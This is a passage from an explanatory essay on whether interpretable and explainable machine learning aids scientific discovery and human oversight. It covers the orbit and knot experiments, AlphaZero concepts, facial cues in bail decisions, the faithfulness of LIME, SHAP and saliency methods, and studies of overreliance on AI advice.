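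The researchers then trained the network further to predict forces. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When the researchers gave a model the masses and relative positions directly, the same procedure recovered Newton's law, so symbolic regression did not cause the failure.

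A network trained to predict the next item needs to keep only the information that helps it do so. Vafa and colleagues found evidence of this in a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the legal moves on its incorrect board matched those on the real one.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the orbit result to the way the experiment represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and so lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network received. They then measured how well a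 linear formula could recover certain quantities from the network's internal activity.

| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(previous) + a(Δt)²

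where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. Suppose that a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2, in units that make the acceleration 1. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.040 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A network that sees only two positions has to estimate this correction, so it learns something equivalent to the force. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead, and its predictions are better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

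The network closest to Newton's theory was therefore the worse predictor. But Liu and colleagues already knew the law when they restricted the network to two positions, and they knew to look for forces. Scientists looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose. Liu and colleagues also gave every sun the same mass, so the network could not learn how the force depends on the sun's mass, and they acknowledge that the network does not produce an equation.

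### A theorem about knots

Mathematicians had more success when they used a network to decide what to study and worked out the explanation themselves. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however someone bends the loop. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the curved space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds and looked for it as follows:

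1. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% for chance, so a connection probably existed.
2. They used feature attribution to measure how much the network's error changed with small changes in each input. Three numbers stood out, and a second network that received only those three was about as accurate as the first.
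3. The three numbers describe two lengths, λ and μ, of which μ is complex. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the "natural slope", which is the real part of λ/μ. For λ = 6 and μ = 1 + i, for instance, it is 3. A linear model that used only the slope was also 78% accurate.

They then conjectured that for some constants c₁ and c₂, every knot of the type they studied satisfies

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

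Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The team found counterexamples by constructing knots of a special form. They added another of the inputs that attribution had ranked highly, the injectivity radius, which roughly measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. With this they could prove a corrected version:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

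By this point the mathematicians no longer needed the network, because a linear model with one input predicted equally well and the proof relied on neither model. If the attribution had been unfaithful to the network, it could have wasted their time but not made the theorem false.

The network's contribution was also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It mainly helped the mathematicians discard unpromising relationships and concentrate on a few. They still had to suspect a connection, choose the inputs and invent the slope. The method needs many examples with known answers. One of the datasets had about 1.7 million knots, which a computer can generate easily. Few sciences have data like that.

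In a second project, Davies and colleagues found a way to calculate certain polynomials from large graphs. They proved that one version of the formula works. A more general version, which would settle a 40-year-old conjecture if true, passed a computer check on about three million cases, but they could not prove it or explain why it held in those cases.

### Chess ideas without words

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for concepts that people did not already have. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a list of weights that gives each chess position a score.

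AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations of the game. For each pair of a preferred and a rejected continuation, the researchers looked for a v with as few large weights as possible that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity in the preferred and rejected continuations. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed.

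Most of the resulting directions were unsuitable for teaching. To find useful ones, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the later version in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because a combination of patterns from grandmasters' games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Out of 1,000 directions, about 17 would survive both stages.

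Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving about 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample is tiny and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. When the researchers trained the weaker version of AlphaZero, they compared concept puzzles with random positions from its games, but they didn't do this for the grandmasters. A puzzle counted as solved only if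 the grandmaster chose the same move as AlphaZero.

Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, nobody has explained them very well. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster wanted to put it immediately. The advanced pawn leaves the enemy king exposed, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. A player can check this line move by move, but the researchers struggled to say what it had in common with other puzzles for the same concept, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture the concept fully. The grandmasters seem to have acquired a skill from examples, much as AlphaZero did.

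### What judges see in a photograph

A model can also suggest a hypothesis when its predictions are fairly poor. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial, a decision they are supposed to base on the defendant's risk. The judges jailed 23.3% of defendants in the data.

A model that used the criminal charge, prior record, age, gender and photograph predicted whether judges would jail a defendant with an AUC of 0.780. A neural network that used only the photograph reached 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the photograph alone achieved 45% of the full model's improvement over guessing. Measured by R², the share was 27%. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants whose photographs gave the highest predicted chance of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest.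 The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

Age, gender, race, skin colour and traits that psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy a face looks, accounted for only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else it had detected, Ludwig and Mullainathan used the following procedure:

1. A program altered a synthetic photograph to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail while changing as little else as possible.
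2. Participants saw pairs of these images and guessed which had the higher prediction. They began only slightly above 50% and reached nearly 70% with feedback.
3. The participants described the difference in words. Many said that one face looked better groomed.
4. Other people rated real photographs for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions.
5. The researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, and participants noticed that some faces were fuller or heavier.

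They used independent participants because researchers looking at the images themselves might see whatever they expected. Both features also predicted judges' decisions. The best-groomed quarter of defendants went to jail 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the difference for heavy faces was 7 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not recognised these patterns.

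A defendant's appearance might indicate risk, which could explain the judges' behaviour. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated that this explanation would require the link between the photograph score and rearrest to have a strength of 1.14, but among released defendants it was 0.61. Nobody can observe rearrests among jailed defendants, but the link would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among released defendants to make up the difference. The researchers tentatively conclude that judges are making errors.

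These findings leave causation open. In a laboratory experiment, members of the public playing judges were more likely to jail people whose photographs the researchers had altered to look less groomed or less heavy-faced. This supports a causal effect on those participants, but real judges have other information and training. The study therefore produced a testable hypothesis about a possible injustice, which is useful for oversight even though the network is a black box and nobody would want to use its predictions in court.

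### When opacity matters

Philosophers disagree about how much a model's opacity limits understanding. Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) explains this as a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to describe. On this view, more evidence about judges and appearance would improve understanding even if the photograph network remained opaque.

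In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede distinguishes between discovering an idea and justifying it. Opacity does little harm if a network only directs scientists' attention and they justify the result in some other way. The knot theorem fits this description well. Duede's argument gives less support to scientists who must rely on the output without an independent check.

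The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to photograph black holes, but the telescopes collect so little of the signal that many different images fit the data. Its scientists therefore run several imaging algorithms with different assumptions. They trust the bright ring around a black hole because it appears in most of the resulting images, but distrust the exact positions of bright spots on the ring because these vary between methods. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could use an opaque machine learning algorithm alongside the others, comparing its results in the same way, and would then have little need to make it interpretable.

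This works only if the methods do not share the same errors. Some machine learning models for black holes learn from simulations of hot gas, which have serious problems reproducing Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. When astronomers tested these simulations against 11 observational constraints, none of the standard ones met all 11. Six less conventional ones did at first, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran it for longer. Scientists cannot say with confidence which assumptions cause the failures. A neural network trained on these simulations could inherit their errors, and making the network interpretable would not correct them.

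Vafa and colleagues' experiment also limits Sullivan's argument. Excellent evidence that their network could predict planets' positions did not show whether it could predict forces, so researchers need separate evidence for each use of a model. Doboszewski and Elder add that ethics can change the answer. An error in an image of a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a defendant may be entitled to know the reasons for a decision.

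In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett worry more about the people who use the models. They warn that scientists may mistake a model's accuracy for their own understanding, and may come to favour questions that AI tools can answer, overlooking others. The first danger is easy to see in the orbit experiment, where someone who looked only at the R² of 0.9999 might conclude that the network had learned physics. Independent checks can reveal that mistake, but they help less with the second danger because they test only the hypotheses people already have.

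### A counterexample before an explanation

Mathematics separates knowledge from understanding more sharply than any other field, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone knows why the result holds. This happened in July 2026 with the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about maps made of polynomials. Such a map turns one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. Its Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's partial derivatives, is nonzero wherever the map is reversible on a small scale. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere must be reversible as a whole, so it never sends two different points to the same place.

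The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports. In an online post, Baez (2026) gave the map, which has three inputs and three outputs. With u = xy, the outputs are

F₁ = y²(3u + 4)(u + 1) + z(u + 1)³

F₂ = 3xy²(3u + 4) + 3xz(u + 1)² + y

F₃ = 2x − x³z − 3x²y

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, u is −3/2, so u + 1 and 3u + 4 both equal −1/2. The first output is then 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0.

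In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with Isabelle, a proof assistant that verifies every logical step. Others published a check in Lean, another proof assistant, on the day of the announcement. Readers can therefore accept the result without trusting Claude or understanding how it found the map.

These checks don't explain why the map works, but a symmetry explains part of it. Replacing (x, y, z) with (tx, y/t, z/t²) multiplies the three outputs by 1/t², 1/t and t. Setting t to −1 turns the second point into the third and leaves the output (−1/4, 0, 0) unchanged, so those two points must have the same output. Other values of t give infinitely many more such collisions. The symmetry also limits the determinant to combinations of xy and x²z, but it does not explain why the determinant is constant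 or how someone might have thought of these polynomials.

The mathematician Terence Tao published a longer explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, on the blog What's new the day after the announcement. Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Such an explanation can help mathematicians look for similar maps or work out which weaker versions of the conjecture might still be true, in a way that checking one example does not.

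*Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that many mathematicians found the speed of these developments unsettling. For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The videos should expose authors who cannot explain their own results at all, but an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote.

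## Do explanation methods describe what a model does?

The mathematicians who used feature attribution to find the knot theorem could confirm the result with a proof. A doctor or loan applicant who receives a post-hoc explanation usually has no such check, so it is very important that the explanation is faithful to the model. Common methods have failed several tests of faithfulness, though many of the failures come from using a method to answer a question it is not suited to.

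### What the methods compute

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a black box near one case with a simple linear model. For a text classifier, it works as follows:

1. A program makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the black box on each copy.
2. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
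3. It fits a linear model, limited to a few words, to the black box's outputs. A word's weight in this model is its attribution.

The linear model g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the black box, z is an altered copy and π(z) is its closeness to the original. For images, the program greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no single patch is responsible. A linear model also fits badly if the black box is highly non-linear near the case, but the program can measure the fit and show it to the user.

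SHAP divides the credit for an output with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which shares out a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players. If there are M inputs, the attribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The result is the same as revealing the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in output when input i is revealed. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive attribution with three properties: the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input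 contributes more. The 46 inputs of the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion subsets, so software estimates the values from a sample.

A model needs a value for every input, so SHAP fills in the unknown ones from a baseline, usually other cases in the training data. The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. Suppose a model predicts the risk of bleeding from two drugs that interact (the figures are invented). The risk is 5% with neither drug, 10% with drug A alone, 5% with drug B alone and 45% with both. For a patient who takes both, the formula for drug A reduces to

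φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

If the baseline is a patient who takes neither drug, drug A gets ½(10 − 5) + ½(45 − 5) = 22.5 percentage points and drug B gets ½(5 − 5) + ½(45 − 10) = 17.5. If the baseline is instead a ward where 80% of patients take only drug A and the rest take neither, v(neither) becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 and v(B) becomes 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 5 = 37.

| Baseline | Baseline risk | Credit to drug A | Credit to drug B |
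|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who takes neither drug | 5% | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| The ward | 9% | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| A patient who takes only drug A | 10% | 0 | 35 |

Each row correctly explains why this patient's risk is higher than the baseline. But stopping drug A would lower the predicted risk by 40 points, from 45% to 5%, whichever baseline the software used. A doctor who took 4.5 to be the effect of stopping the drug would greatly underestimate it.

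*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early saliency map for images, based on the gradient, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a tiny change in each pixel. A gradient can be zero even for an important input. Suppose a score equals an input as it rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input has raised the score by 1. A variant called Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. From a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

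A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. A program typically searches for the smallest such change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people understand, contest and alter automated decisions. For example, the rule list for Broward County predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences. It would predict no arrest if that person had one prior offence, or if they were 24. Anyone with access to the model can confirm both statements by running it, but neither reveals the other rules.

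### Maps that ignore the model

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

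Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did those of GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input, so the outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original ones.

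Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model or training data. A map that outlines a bird looks convincing because a person would look at the bird too, so visual appeal is poor evidence that a map is faithful to the model.

Passing these tests shows only that a method responds to the model, not that it describes the model correctly. Whether a method fails can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

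### Methods that contradict one another

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such methods, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial that a bankruptcy had made more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

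The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets (two tabular, one of news articles and one of photographs). Their measures included how many of the most important inputs two methods shared, and whether the methods gave those inputs the same order and sign. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both used patches of pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

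Two explanation methods may disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement does not prove that either is unfaithful. For example, if a model computes 3x₁ + x₂, and x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ is 2, the gradient ranks x₁ first, because a small change in x₁ affects the output three times as much as the same change in x₂. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero ranks x₂ first, because x₂ contributes 2 to the output and x₁ only 0.3. This difference probably explains why gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other on the COMPAS data but not with Integrated Gradients.

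People who receive the explanations rarely make this distinction. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of responses either described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said there was no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Users would then not have to choose, but two methods can agree and both be misleading about what the user wants to know. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) also warns that people can manipulate explanations.

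### What the impossibility theorems prove

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an engineer may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large family of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

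The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

In an invented example, an applicant earns £50,000, the baseline income is £20,000, and all other inputs stay fixed. Under model 1, the chance of approval rises steadily from 30% at £20,000 to 60% at £50,000 and keeps rising. Under model 2, it is also 30% at £20,000, but it peaks at 70% at £40,000 and is still falling when it reaches 60% at £50,000. A complete attribution method must credit income with 30 points in both models. Earning slightly more would raise the applicant's chance of approval under model 1 and lower it under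 model 2, but the applicant cannot tell from the attribution which model applies.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any behaviour near the case and any attribution value. They treat the user's question as a test with two possible answers. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the test gets each answer right, in the worst case over all models that fit that answer. For any test that uses only the attribution,

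specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The input can vary over a range around the case, and some of the baseline lies outside the range the user asks about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this, but linear models do not.
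- The user knows nothing else about the model, such as how its training data or learning algorithm limit its shape.

The last assumption means the methods could still work in practice, since training might rarely produce a curve like model 2's. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether each method could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method's accuracy was close to that of guessing, though the test there concerned single pixels, which few users would ask about.

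*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result for much simpler functions, with one group of correlated inputs. It also shows that giving credit to groups of inputs can overcome this limit. In the bleeding example, a grouped explanation could assign the 40 points to the combination of drugs instead of splitting them between the individual drugs.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, and an engineer wants to know whether moving one input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries would detect such an effect at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of the time, without false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Ten pixels of a watermark would need roughly 20,000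 queries, which is still practical for a fast model.

### Finding a flaw that nobody mentioned

An engineer can test whether a model relies on a watermark only after suspecting that it might. Explanations are especially valuable when they reveal flaws that nobody had thought of, as they sometimes have. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of new posts correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A reader can tell from these words that something is wrong, even without having suspected the headers beforehand.

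Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how far this extends to images. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and gave every image in one class a false clue, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the clue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

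Saliency methods highlighted the tag both for faulty networks that relied on it and for normal networks that ignored it. The researchers scored how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the dog photographs, the four methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence of a fault. No method reliably revealed that a network depended on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

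They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants saw a saliency map from SmoothGrad, some saw the training images that most influenced the output, and some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on concepts a user names. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

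| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warned of false clues | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned of false clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation were less enthusiastic about the faulty model than the control group, but their median answer was neutral. Only those who received both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject it. Another drawback of TCAV is that someone must think of the false clue before they can name it as a concept.

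*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown false clues. But it scores the explanation methods themselves, and a person might still overlook the evidence in an explanation. Querying a model can also find unexpected flaws without any explanation method, as in Liu and Yang's audit of clinical models. However, those models used tabular data, where an auditor can vary one meaningful input at a time.

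### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* gives the strongest recent defence of these methods. It argues that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. To test this with SHAP, the researchers plotted each input's attribution against its value across many training cases, averaged the points into a curve, and added up the curves to predict new cases. They fitted only a constant, so any success had to come from the explanations.

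They applied this to 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box. They also tested partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction when one input is set to the same value for every case. In the table below, AUC is calculated against actual outcomes, and R² against the black box's own outputs.

| Predictor | AUC on outcomes | R² with the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 | 1 |
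| GAM trained on the outcomes | 0.900 | not given |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.80 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence plots | 0.890 | 0.70 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | 0.883 | not given |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.54 |

The SHAP curves had an AUC only 0.022 lower than the black box's. When the researchers shuffled the values within each curve, the R² for SHAP fell from 0.80 to −0.42, which is worse than predicting the average every time. The explanations therefore contained information about the models.

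A high AUC does not show that an explanation is faithful to a particular model, since the linear model reached 0.883 without ever seeing the black box. R² is a better measure of faithfulness, and by that measure even the SHAP curves missed about a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs. Some of that variation must come from interactions, like the one between the two drugs, which separate curves cannot represent. Rudin's objection also still applies, because a user cannot tell from the average which cases the explanation gets wrong.

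These results are compatible with the impossibility theorems, which concern a single attribution. In the income example, one applicant's credit of 30 points is consistent with both models. But if income doesn't interact with anything else, an analyst can plot the credits of many applicants with different incomes and see the whole curve, including the fall after £40,000. An auditor can make that plot, but a rejected applicant usually sees only one explanation.

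The test also doesn't measure whether a person can use an explanation. A computer can add up forty curves exactly, while a reader may look only at the three largest attributions. The researchers acknowledge that an explanation could score well and still be useless to a practitioner. A person who wants readable curves could also use the GAM, which predicted slightly better than the SHAP reconstruction and has curves that are faithful by design.

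The study also tested five established measures of explanation quality by damaging explanations and checking whether each measure scored the intact version higher. Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether attributions match the changes in output from replacing groups of inputs, did so 98% of the time. Measures that give higher scores to explanations focused on a few inputs did so only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance, so a short explanation may score well on them because it is damaged.

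### Matching the method to the question

Two explanation methods can disagree about which inputs matter and both be correct, because they can measure different things. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained XGBoost on 20 random inputs unrelated to the outcome. The model fitted chance patterns in its small training set, and SHAP showed that it used many of the inputs. Permutation importance, the scrambling test that Breiman used on the hepatitis data, showed that none of them helped it predict new cases.

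| Method | Question it can answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | Would a tiny change in this input change the output? | The output changes smoothly at that point |
| LIME | Which parts of this case matter most when a program removes or alters them? | The linear model closely fits the altered copies |
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients, one case | How does the difference from a baseline divide among the inputs? | The user knows the baseline and wants that comparison |
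| SHAP, many cases | Which inputs does the model use overall? | Interactions are weak, or the user checks them separately |
| Permutation importance | Which inputs help the model predict new cases? | The test uses data the model was not trained on |
| Counterfactual explanation | Would this particular change alter the output? | Someone runs the model on the changed case |

For a linear model, attributions also answer questions about larger changes, because an input has the same effect everywhere.

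Several of these methods can give misleading results when inputs are correlated. When a program shuffles one input or fills in missing ones from other people's records, it can create impossible cases, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms. The model had no training data for such cases, so its outputs may be meaningless, but they still count towards the explanation. Molnar and colleagues note that an analyst sometimes wants to include such cases, for instance to learn how a model reacts to unfamiliar data. But including them can mislead an analyst who wants to know how the model treats real patients.

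## Do explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation does little for oversight unless it helps the reader make better decisions. To test this, researchers give people a task and an AI system's advice, show some of them an explanation as well, and compare the results. On average, adding an explanation improves decisions very little over advice alone. In some experiments, explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice.

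### Accuracy, overreliance and rejected advice

The simplest measure is the accuracy of the person and the AI system together, which is the share of final decisions that are correct. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe two opposite errors that lower it. Some users rely on the system too much and miss its mistakes (overreliance), while others rely on themselves and ignore its correct recommendations.

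An explanation can lead people to make fewer errors when an AI system is right but more when it is wrong. Suppose that users without an explanation reach the right answer in 80% of the cases where the system is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. Suppose also that an explanation makes them more willing to follow the system, which changes these figures to 90% and 20%. The table shows the results for 100 cases, and all the figures are invented.

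| AI system's accuracy | Explanation? | Correct when the AI is right | AI mistakes caught | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | No | 72 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 77 |
| 90% | Yes | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 83 |
| 60% | No | 48 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 68 |
| 60% | Yes | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 62 |

With the more accurate system, the explanation raises total accuracy by six points even though users catch two mistakes instead of five. A hospital that only wants more correct diagnoses would keep the explanation, but one that relies on its doctors to catch the system's mistakes should worry about it. With the less accurate system, the explanation lowers total accuracy. When the system is right in 75% of cases, total accuracy is the same with or without the explanation.

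Counting wrong answers can overstate overreliance, because some people would have made the same mistake without advice. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts changes of mind. A switch is harmful when someone abandons a correct first judgement for the AI system's wrong answer, and helpful when they abandon a wrong first judgement for its correct answer.

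### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, separate groups of people classified cases with different kinds of support. Haag measured effects as the difference in average accuracy between two groups, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

| AI advice with an explanation, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
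|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice without an explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these effects would be about 8 and 1.4 points. The first comparison combines the benefits of the advice and the explanation, so only the second measures what explanations add.

Even the average effect of 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias found larger effects. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which covered only nine articles, also found a small, non-significant effect.

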